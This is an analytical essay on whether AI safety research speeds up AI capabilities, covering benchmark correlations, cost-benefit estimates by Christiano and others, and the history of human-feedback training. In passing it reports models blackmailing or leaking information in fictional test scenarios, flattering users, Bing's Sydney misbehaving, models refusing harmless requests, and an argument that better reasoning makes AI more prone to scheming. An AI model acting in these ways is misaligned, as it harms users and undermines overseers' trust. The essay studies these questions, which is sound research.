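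Across chat models tested on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a formula based on the calibration term alone correlated at 0.20. Developers can therefore measure calibration almost separately from capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped. There is less evidence about honesty. Ren and colleagues take the negative results for sycophancy as a hint that a separate measure is possible, but the misconception tests they studied don't provide one.

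### Results on newer models

In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 capabilities and safety benchmarks and dropped eight that gave uninformative or unreliable rankings. They checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Safety benchmarks often didn't. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capabilities than with other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capabilities were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after it.

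The earlier warning changed little about the use of BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between models' capabilities and their scores on the part of BBQ in which the passage does supply the answer, and they criticised Google DeepMind for using it as a safety metric. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score still correlates more closely with reasoning than with other measures of bias. Companies often report this score as their only bias result when they release a new model.

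They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that format predicted this better than the safety or capabilities concept being tested. In the 2024 results, TruthfulQA and many of the capabilities benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, while the jailbreak tests require free-form answers, so some of the difference between them may come from format. Format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also has free-form answers and still had a correlation of 0.79.

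Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Models' scores on safe and unsafe records together had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores. When the researchers counted only how often models recognised safe records as safe, the correlation with MMLU was 0.16. For the first nine models alone, this second correlation had been 0.85.

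Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capabilities and good behaviour. When they expanded the sample to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though the data are too noisy to say whether the relationship weakened. Models with similar capabilities scores also differed in safety from one developer to another, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that developers' choices have a large effect. *PropensityBench* (2025) also reports only a weak correlation between models' unsafe tendencies and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the highest levels of unsafe tendencies, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most models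 with higher ratings.

The newer studies support the general claim that some safety measures track capabilities and others don't. They give less reason to trust any particular coefficient, which can change a lot with the scoring rule or the choice of models.

### What the correlations leave out

A reader, shash42, raised the most important objection under a forum post that introduced the 2024 study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The correlations come from models that companies have already released, so they partly reflect how companies built those models. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have also had more safety research to draw on. Safety scores could therefore rise with capabilities even if neither caused the other. If developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the strongly negative correlation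 for WMDP could become positive. Anyone could also get a low correlation by choosing suitable models.

The co-author adamk conceded in reply that the correlations don't show an intrinsic or causal connection and may not persist in models with new safety techniques. He defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models grow, and suggested comparing only models built in similar ways. In the study, the correlation for human-written jailbreaks did vary with the type of model, from −0.79 among base models to −0.31 among chat models.

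A second difficulty is that the correlations show roughly how safety scores change as capabilities increase, whereas a capabilities externality is the effect of safety research on capabilities. For example, the sycophancy result suggests that more capable models flatter people more. It doesn't follow that a project to reduce flattery would make models less capable, or that it would leave their capabilities unchanged. To measure the effect on capabilities, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the new method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022.

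The correlations are more informative about S than about C. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, it will probably improve without help from safety researchers, so working on it will have little counterfactual effect. The main lesson adamk and his co-authors draw is that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scale won't solve. They even hope that researchers will find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities. A high correlation makes a benchmark a bad measure of safety research, but it can also mean that future models will be safer.

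Correlation also doesn't measure how much a benchmark's scores change as models become more capable. If the facts quiz scores in the invented example ranged from 50.1 to 50.5 instead of from 30 to 70, with the models in the same order, the correlation would still be 0.9. But the scores would differ so little that nobody could pass off a more capable model as a big advance in safety. Another reader, nostalgebraist, made this point under the same post, and adamk largely agreed.

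Before-and-after tests also miss ideas that other people build on later. If an interpretability team publishes an explanation of how a network does arithmetic, its measured effect on capabilities is zero because the team hasn't changed the network. If engineers elsewhere use the explanation to design a better network two years later, the gain will appear in their results. Bushnaq's tech tree was about insights of this kind, so he could accept every measurement in the anomaly detection example and keep his view. *Safetywashing* doesn't help here either, because it left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors for lack of well-established benchmarks. Capabilities tests also miss the effect of a method that only makes a model easier to sell. Hendrycks and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed about how much such commercial value matters.

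The questionnaire partly covers this gap, because authors have to consider whether their work would help other people's research on general capabilities. But their answer is a forecast, and they have an interest in the result. Hendrycks and Mazeika include sample answers for five papers, including two that Hendrycks co-wrote. One of these, known as Jiminy Cricket, tests whether AI agents behave morally in text adventure games. To run the experiments faster, the researchers modified a popular software library so that a language model could produce text more efficiently. According to its sample answers, this "contributes to general capabilities research", but the box for general goals is still left unticked, on the grounds that other tools already offered similar speedups.

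That argument about counterfactual effects is reasonable and may well be right, but an author could use much the same sentence to excuse a more important speedup. Defenders of the questionnaire can reply that a written answer gives reviewers something specific to dispute, which is better than saying nothing about capabilities. This works only if someone independent reads the answers. The two measurements are easier to check, since anyone with the model and the method can repeat them.

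### Whether broader measures correlate more

If broad safety work usually advances capabilities, one might expect broad safety measures to track capabilities more closely than narrow ones. A few results in *Safetywashing* look relevant, because some benchmarks have both a total score and scores for their parts:

| Benchmark | Correlation of the total | Correlations of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
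| HaluEval (recognising made-up claims) | 0.57 | 0.18 to 0.89 |
| RuLES (following rules) | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The total for ETHICS has a higher correlation than any of its parts, but the totals for HaluEval and RuLES don't. The result for ETHICS also has a dull statistical explanation. Adding up several scores averages out the noise in each, so the total tends to track whatever the parts have in common more closely. For k parts with equal variance, if each has a correlation of r with capabilities and each pair has a correlation of q, then

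correlation of the total = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × q)

If five parts each correlate with capabilities at r = 0.6 and with each other at q = 0.4, their total score correlates with capabilities at about 0.83, close to the real figure for ETHICS. Averaging can also strengthen a negative correlation, and may have done so for WMDP. All the parts of ETHICS test moral judgement, so its total score isn't broad in the sense of covering many failure modes.

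A better test would need a measure of safety in general, and there may not be one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used results from 134 models to look for common factors behind eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' scores and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly models refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

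To test the argument from breadth directly, researchers would have to apply many safety methods to the same model, count how many kinds of failure each one reduces, and measure how each one affects capabilities. Both Ren and colleagues and Desai and colleagues compared finished models instead of methods, so we can't tell from their data whether broad methods raise capabilities more than narrow ones.

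## The view that the capabilities cost is small, and how to estimate it

Nobody has run such a test, so anyone choosing between safety projects has to estimate the capabilities cost. Paul Christiano, who did early work on human feedback training, offered an estimate in 2023 in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post that calls speeding up public progress towards human-level AI "obviously bad". Christiano also wants to slow the development of unsafe AI, and he agrees that, other things being equal, safety researchers should pick the topics that accelerate capabilities least. But he doesn't think this should influence their choice of projects much.

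### Christiano's three numbers

His estimate multiplies three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano uses 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
- B is how much safety researchers advance capabilities if they ignore the issue, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
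- C is how bad it is to speed up capabilities by a month, compared with how good it is to speed up safety research by a month. He uses 10.

The harm from the acceleration is then A × B × C, or 1% to 10%, of the value of the safety work.

To see why, suppose a field has 1,000 AI researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. In a month, those 100 move safety research forward by a month, but they also advance capabilities as much as ten capabilities researchers would. If 1,000 people would move capabilities forward by a month, ten would move them forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. With C at 10, those seven hours do as much harm as losing about three days of safety research, which leaves a net gain of about 27 days.

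Christiano's letters differ from those in the earlier formula for the change in total risk. His A × B corresponds to that formula's C, which is capabilities progress, and his C corresponds to h.

He estimates C by asking what else people are doing to prepare for advanced AI. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of preparation, then losing a month of all ten is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research. He thinks C used to be much lower, because people were doing little else that helped, and he expects it to rise as the wider world responds to AI.

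The result depends heavily on B:

| B | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

How broadly useful a project is doesn't obviously affect A or C, so the argument from breadth amounts to claiming that B is high for broad work. The work does net harm only if B exceeds 1 / (A × C), which is 1 if A is 10% and 10 if A is 1%. For that to happen, people doing broad safety research would have to advance capabilities at least as much as if they were trying to, and perhaps ten times as much.

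Christiano's impression is that many people concerned about AI safety put B near 1, and near 10 for good alignment work. He calls this the most substantive disagreement. If B were 1, he would find the externality worth thinking about, and if it were 10, he would treat it as a major consideration in choosing projects.

A value of 10 isn't absurd, because a few ideas can matter far more than the rest. In another discussion, one of Christiano's critics argued that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from safety researchers, because they look for designs more interesting than a bigger version of the last model. Christiano replied that most such ideas don't end up affecting progress. In his view, the field keeps overrating clever ideas and underrating simply spending more on larger models. He thinks safety-minded people have sped up AI mainly by deliberately scaling up models, above all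 when OpenAI trained GPT-3. If he is right, their example is a reason not to work on capabilities deliberately, but it is weak evidence about the side effects of safety research.

He also gets a low estimate by considering the number of researchers. He guesses that adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and depend on limited computing power. Adding the same number of safety researchers should speed it up by less than 1%, because they aren't trying to speed it up.

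The estimate is for an average safety researcher, but it can be adapted to a single project. If the project's researchers achieve s times as much for safety as average ones, the cost is A × B × C / s times the benefit. A project that does a tenth as much good as the average therefore has ten times the relative cost. Christiano suspects that many people who call a project harmful on balance really believe it does little for safety. He thinks they should say so, since that would be reason enough not to do it.

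### Two corrections

Christiano then makes two corrections, both of which make him worry less. C is based on the assumption that safety research is only a tenth of everything that makes AI safer, but the estimate assumes that only capabilities research makes AI more capable. Faster computers, product experience and a growing pool of skilled people also accelerate AI progress. He attributes less than 30% of the acceleration to capabilities research, which reduces the capabilities cost from 1–10% to at most 0.3–3%. His own figure is about 1%.

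The other correction is for the research lost by being careful. Christiano guesses that if safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics, the loss would be at least two to four times as bad as if they did 30% less work on every topic, because each additional researcher on a topic adds less than the one before.

Christiano's guess could be right only if adding people to a topic brings steeply diminishing returns, as a simple model shows. Suppose there are ten equally promising topics, and progress on each is proportional to the number of people working on it raised to the power p. If everyone leaves three topics and spreads out evenly over the other seven, total progress falls to 0.7^(1 − p) of what it was. If instead every topic loses 30% of its people, total progress falls to 0.7^p. With p at 0.25, the losses are about 23% and 9%, so avoiding topics loses nearly three times as much progress.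 With p at 0.5, the two losses are equal. Avoiding the three least promising topics would reduce progress less.

### Ratios and differences

The safety-to-capabilities ratio suggests an obvious rule, which is to choose the project with the highest ratio. Christiano gives a case where this goes wrong. One project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where each unit takes similar labour to discover. The first has an unlimited ratio and the second a ratio of only 10, but he prefers the second. He would rank projects by

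safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. The second project is better whenever X is below 9.

A given amount of labour advances safety more than it advances AI research as a whole, because it makes up a larger share of the safety field. With this adjustment, his other numbers imply that X is A × C, or between 0.1 and 1. The second project is then worth 9 to 9.9 units, and the first is worth 1.

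The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey proposes a different test, which is whether a project's ratio of safety to capabilities is higher than the rest of the world's. In his model, a good outcome requires enough safety for the level of capabilities, so the chance of one rises with the ratio of total safety work to total capabilities work. If the world devotes 3% of its effort to safety, a project that is half safety and half capabilities helps, and only a project that is more than 97% capabilities does harm.

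For a small project, Carey's test amounts to Christiano's subtraction with X set to the world's ratio s/c, about 0.03. The project changes s/c by an amount proportional to its safety contribution minus s/c times its capabilities contribution. Christiano's formula gives the same X if A is 3% and C is 1, so that a month of acceleration does exactly as much harm as a month of safety research does good.

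Here are four invented projects under several values of X:

| Safety, capabilities | Ratio | Value if X = 0.03 | Value if X = 1 | Value if X = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 1 | 10 | 9.97 | 9 | −10 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | −19 |
| 1, 5 | 0.2 | 0.85 | −4 | −99 |

A ratio can show whether a project meets a threshold, but not how much good the project does. The ratio is more useful to someone who can expand a project at will, or who will accept only a fixed amount of acceleration.

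A commenter objected to Carey's test that if the average participant does a lot of harm, doing slightly less harm than average isn't good. In Carey's model only the ratio matters, so diluting a bad average does help. But the objection works if time matters too, as in the commenter's example of 100 capabilities researchers causing a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers had found a plan to prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that the relevant average should cover the whole period up to advanced AI, giving most weight to futures in which one's work could make a difference. If the world will turn sharply towards safety in those futures, the project has to beat an average much higher than 3%.

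One forum writer who likes the ratio also describes how people misuse it. They join an AI company to work on alignment, look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to justify to their friends. The subtraction rule doesn't prevent this, since they can also choose a convenient X.

### Work that others would do anyway

Broadly useful safety research adds little to AI capabilities, partly because many other people are working on the same things. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, who wants to make AI better at philosophy and other conceptual reasoning, argues that AI companies already push so hard on general capabilities that outsiders can add little. If a new training technique is useful for many purposes, other researchers or a future AI model will probably find it soon.

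Suppose a safety team publishes a trick that puts developers ten days ahead, and that twenty people at AI companies would otherwise have found it after three months of work. If a dangerous system is due within those three months, it may arrive ten days sooner. If it is due years later, most of the lead disappears, because developers would have had the trick by then anyway. Developers still save the labour of twenty people for three months, or five person-years. Shared among 10,000 researchers, that is a little over four hours each.

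*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that some people hold three incompatible beliefs: that outsiders can easily improve the abilities AI needs for safety research, that those abilities overlap with general ones, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements to general abilities. The commenter thinks these beliefs can be compatible and gives the example of Ainu, a language with few living speakers. One of those speakers could greatly improve a model's ability to hold an ethical debate in Ainu but couldn't improve its ability to do so in English, even though the two abilities overlap heavily. So the redundancy argument is persuasive for general abilities but much weaker for neglected ones. The commenter worries more about abilities that would help an AI take over but that no company is trying to train, such as finding flaws in the systems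 meant to contain it.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the excuse that someone else would have made the same discovery anyway. It argues that few researchers work at the cutting edge, and that before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure to find every improvement. For example, a small group of enthusiasts knew about step-by-step reasoning for a few years before companies took it up. This shows that people can overlook a valuable idea and that an outsider's discovery can matter. But the post itself describes the market before ChatGPT as unusually inefficient, so the example is a poor guide to a period when companies compete hard for such ideas.

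The post also warns that if every alignment researcher relied on this excuse, the small accelerations would add up. That's true, but Christiano's estimate already accounts for this, because it compares the acceleration caused by the whole safety field with the field's total safety progress.

### Whether early gains compound

The same post argues that capabilities grow roughly exponentially for a while, so a slight push today could bring the first lethal system much closer. A commenter disputed that this follows from exponential growth. If capabilities double every year, a sudden 10% jump brings every later milestone forward by about fifty days, whether the jump comes early or late, because that is how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

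The reply holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, because a jump ahead then saves exactly the time the field would have needed to make the same progress. Suppose progress is faster than exponential, with its speed proportional to the square of the current level. A 10% jump saves about eleven months when ten years remain before the curve becomes vertical, and about one month when one year remains. The early jump saves more time because the field is slower at that point, and the amount of time saved does not grow afterwards.

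The post's author answered with the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. This is a better argument, because the discovery changes how many people and computers work on AI as well as how capable AI is. A well-publicized discovery could therefore accelerate AI far more than its technical content would alone. Christiano thinks people should object to companies that deliberately generate excitement, rather than to safety research that makes products more viable.

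He also thinks that some acceleration now means less later. If researchers leave an easy improvement unused, which he calls an "overhang", people will underestimate what AI can do, and progress will be slower at first but faster and more abrupt when someone uses it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* responds that removing an overhang and discovering a new capability are the same activity. Both descriptions can be true, but removing an overhang helps only if somebody would soon have done so anyway and the earlier demonstration doesn't attract much new investment or lead to further discoveries.

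### Research that needs years in sequence

Nate Soares thinks a large gain in safety can't make up for a small acceleration if the gain is of the wrong kind. He imagines that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 years of researchers' labour. Many people can work in parallel on 900 of those years, in five-year chunks. The other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks, which can run at the same time but don't go faster with more people. If such an AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Shortening that to 24 years is fatal, even in exchange for completing all 900 years of parallel work.

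Soares's numbers are deliberately artificial, but he thinks the real problem is similar. Many researchers could divide up the work of studying how existing models behave. Finding the right concepts for minds and goals may take one person years of solitary thought, or require a new generation who grew up with the previous concepts and can see their flaws. He gives general relativity and the history of mathematical analysis as examples. When people tell him that their research produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress, he suspects that they are using up scarce years to gain labour that was already plentiful.

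In Christiano's terms, this is an argument about C. In the imaginary case, C isn't constant, because losing a month does no harm while there is time to spare but prevents the work from being finished in time when there is none. But nobody knows how many years the slowest part will take. If it is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 50 years, losing two years reduces the chance of finishing by four percentage points, and losing a month reduces it by about 0.17 points. Soares could therefore be right about the importance of sequential work and still have to treat the harm from each lost month as finite.

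Christiano disputes Soares's claim that alignment progress is sequential while capabilities progress isn't, and says Soares doesn't really present any evidence for it. That is a little harsh, since the examples from physics and mathematics are some evidence. But those fields needed a new framework, and nobody yet knows whether alignment does too. Soares's model would be much weaker if capabilities progress also depended on a slow series of conceptual breakthroughs.

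Other preparation takes time too, such as persuading governments to agree to a pause and building technology to verify compliance. Christiano tries to count these and other extra categories in C. Someone who thinks they matter much more than safety research would use a figure well above 10.

### A survey on measuring capabilities

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. The measurements would help people notice many kinds of danger, and companies could agree to take precautions when a system reached a given level of capability. The measurements might also reveal commercial uses, attract investment and help developers improve their designs. Cotra expected the project to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

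She worried about the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for a risky project to go ahead whenever even one of many people who could start it is too optimistic. So she asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI whether the project would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else the money could do. Thirty replied:

| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
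| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Only 16 people said their first instinct was to like the idea, and 11 felt torn. So some people judged an acceleration worth accepting despite their unease, as the subtraction rule allows.

Soares was one of those who had no idea. He feared that the tests would miss the real problems and give false reassurance, and he saw no workable plan for what to do if they did find something dangerous. He wanted people to work on hard limits on capabilities instead. Oliver Habryka leaned positive. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training a leading model on many different games, but that cheaper experiments were probably fine. He was less confident in the value of general interpretability research than in the value of Cotra's project.

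The result is good evidence that others shared Cotra's view, but weaker evidence that the view was right, because she chose whom to ask and told them her opinion in the invitation. Seventeen people didn't reply. The group was also small and closely connected. Christiano was among the respondents, and Cotra disclosed that they were married. She didn't ask respondents to estimate how large the acceleration would be.

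### Turning a technical gain into days

The size of a capability improvement can be estimated by its *compute-equivalent gain*, a measure that Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023. This is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement another way. If a better prompting method raises a model's score as much as quadrupling training compute would, the method's compute-equivalent gain is 4. Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques that developers add after the main training, such as giving a model tools or having it choose the best of several answers. Most of these techniques had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5.

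To turn a gain into time, one also needs to know how fast AI is advancing. Let G be the compute-equivalent gain, and let g be the factor by which effective training compute grows each year, counting both more hardware and better methods. Then

days saved = 365 × ln(G) / ln(g)

If g is 10, a gain of 5 is worth 255 days, a gain of 1.1 is worth about 15 days, and a gain of 1.005 (equivalent to half a percent more compute) is worth about 19 hours. These figures assume that nobody else would have found the improvement, so they are upper limits for anything others would soon discover.

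The before-and-after tests that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend can provide the change in performance for this calculation. The result still depends on the benchmark, because a technique can be worth a lot of compute on mathematics problems and none on anything else. No one can directly measure the compute-equivalent gain from a tool that only helps engineers work faster, so estimating it requires guessing what improvements they will make with the tool.

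### Figures from 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI systems doing AI research.

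This makes each of Christiano's numbers harder to estimate. A headcount of human researchers is now a poor measure of A, because AI systems do a growing part of the research, and companies may assign them mostly to capabilities. B could be higher for safety work that makes these systems more reliable, since unreliable ones slow down any project. His first correction also needs revising, because the systems' research is now another large source of the acceleration he attributed to human research, hardware and products.

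The same technical gain also saves less time when the field moves faster. A half-percent gain would save about 19 hours at the tenfold yearly growth above, but only about nine and a half hours at twice that pace. This isn't clearly good news, because each hour may matter more when less time is left.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some evidence about C from an economic model in which an AI company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capabilities research delays them. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the best plan Gan describes for using customers' computing power, with most of the safety research done early, reduces the chance to 51%. It reduces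 a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most about one more percentage point.

In this model, delay adds little once safety research has plenty of resources, which suggests a fairly low C. But the regulator in the model limits how late any capability can arrive, so the result doesn't cover delays of many years. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share of safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside, "unless safety work also advances capability".

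Some safety projects might also do harm unrelated to timing, which A × B × C leaves out. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that better conceptual reasoning would make AI systems more likely to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals secretly while appearing to cooperate. The people who propose such work agree that scheming is a much more important downside than faster progress, but expect the gain in safety to outweigh it. An estimate for such a project needs a separate term for this harm, which is no smaller just because companies are already racing ahead on general capabilities.

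### A worked estimate

Suppose that five researchers spend a year building a tool that traces a model's bad behaviour to the training data responsible. The tool would help against many failure modes, and engineers could also use it to improve products. Suppose also that 1,000 of 50,000 AI researchers work on safety, so A, the share who work on safety, is 2%. The numbers below are guesses meant to show the method.

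1. If the five are average safety researchers, they contribute 5/1,000 of a year's safety progress, or 1.8 days.
2. If developers use the tool to improve their training data, the improvement is equivalent to 0.5% more training compute. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, this is worth 0.79 days.
3. The chance that developers use the tool in this way is 20%. Because others would probably build something similar, only 10% of the lead remains by the time dangerous systems arrive. The expected acceleration is 0.79 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016 days, or 23 minutes.
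4. With C at 10, those 23 minutes do as much harm as losing 0.16 days of safety research.

The project's net value is 1.8 − 0.16 = 1.64 days of safety research, and the capabilities cost is about 9% of the benefit.

These guesses are already less favourable to the project than Christiano's. If research accounts for 30% of progress, as he estimates, five average capabilities researchers would speed up AI by about 16 minutes in a year. The safety team's 23 minutes would then make B about 1.4, compared with his 0.1.

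Each guess could easily be wrong. Suppose that the estimator is 90% sure of each of these ranges:

| Quantity | Central guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | 1.8 days | 0.9 to 3.7 days |
| Gain, as extra training compute | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.5% |
| Chance that developers use it | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Share of the lead that remains | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| C | 10 | 3 to 30 |

Taking the worst end of every range would make the cost more than fifteen times the benefit, but the guesses are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each quantity follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of multiples, one can combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms. The ranges extend by factors of about 2, 5, 2, 3 and 3 on either side of the central guesses, so the combined factor is

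exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 11.5

The capabilities cost is therefore between about 0.8% and 100% of the benefit, and the project has roughly a one in twenty chance of doing net harm. The average cost is 0.44 days, against an average benefit of 2.0 days. The average cost is higher than the central guess because a few bad outcomes would be much worse than the typical one.

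Someone who accepts Bushnaq's tech tree might expect the tool to be worth 5% more compute instead of 0.5%. With everything else unchanged, the chance of net harm rises to about 46%, and the average loss rises to 4.3 days, more than twice the benefit. They would have to believe that B is about 14, meaning each member of the safety team advances capabilities as much as fourteen average capabilities researchers. The project breaks even on average when the central guess for the gain is about 2.3%.

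## What human feedback training and interpretability did for capabilities

The estimate for the imaginary debugging tool depended on guesses about what developers would do with it. Human feedback training and interpretability are two kinds of broadly useful safety research that have existed long enough for us to replace some of the guesses with evidence. Human feedback training gives people more control over how a model behaves without explaining why it behaves that way, while interpretability research tries to understand the model. If the four-step argument is right, both should have helped make AI more capable.

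### A small model that people preferred to a large one

OpenAI first put its alignment research into a product with InstructGPT, a family of models made from GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call this objective misaligned, because a good prediction of a webpage may be false, offensive or useless to the person asking. They also had a longer-term motive for trying human feedback on real customers' requests, since several proposals for aligning systems more capable than humans use it as a building block.

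GPT-3 first learned to imitate good answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. A reward model then learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning followed. About 40 contractors did most of the writing and ranking.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons, and still did in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

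The gains in safety were mixed. On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and when prompted to produce toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

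### Unlocking what GPT-3 could already do

The preference results alone don't show that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3. Human feedback training at first lowered the model's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the human feedback training.

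OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that training with human feedback "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found difficult to bring out through prompts. This training can teach the model little that is new, because it uses less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 already answered properly about half the time, and InstructGPT did so more reliably.

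The compute-equivalent gain shows how much depends on the yardstick. InstructGPT's smallest model beat one 135 times its size. If training compute is proportional to size, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is worth

365 × ln(135) / ln(10) ≈ 778 days

or more than two years of progress. On the tests where InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, the same formula gives a negative number. A customer who wanted an email rewritten got the two years, and a researcher who wanted a model that understood harder texts got nothing. Ouyang and colleagues drew the commercial conclusion themselves. For their customers' tasks, they wrote, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

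### What ChatGPT owed to it

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gives the fullest answer to Nielsen's charge that this work helped start a race among AI companies. Christiano, who worked on human feedback training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argues that researchers can't study the harder problems of alignment until someone has implemented the basic solution and seen where it fails. He also thinks that the method had little effect on revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered. He makes a "wild" guess that his work on human feedback and early language models brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

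Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. In his view, human feedback training was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just started a race between Google and Microsoft. He put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI spending, including spending inside large companies. Habryka estimated that total at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, which made the $10 billion 2% to 5% of it, a share Christiano was happy to accept.

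Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much closer ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building human-level AI. He credited human feedback training with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figures comes to at least four to eight weeks.

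So the dispute depends on what OpenAI would have released without the method. The participants found some evidence, none of it clean:

- OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano reports real but modest differences between them. The two may have differed in other ways too.
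- Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He took it as an example of what companies get without reinforcement learning. But he was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another participant pointed to faults that suggested Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.
- By Habryka's account, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own version of the method, apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT would have done this or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed, since that team's leader also had safety motives.

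The comparison of the two OpenAI models supports Christiano less than it seems to, because both models learned from human ratings. It suggests that OpenAI could have done without the reinforcement learning, but provides little evidence about whether it could have done without human feedback.

Timing gives Christiano better support. InstructGPT models became the default for OpenAI's paying developers in January 2022, and the public excitement came ten months later, when anyone could use ChatGPT for free in a chat window. Habryka could answer that OpenAI would not have released ChatGPT to everyone if the model had kept embarrassing the company. A commenter made a similar point, guessing that reinforcement learning does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide what to release largely based on the bad ones.

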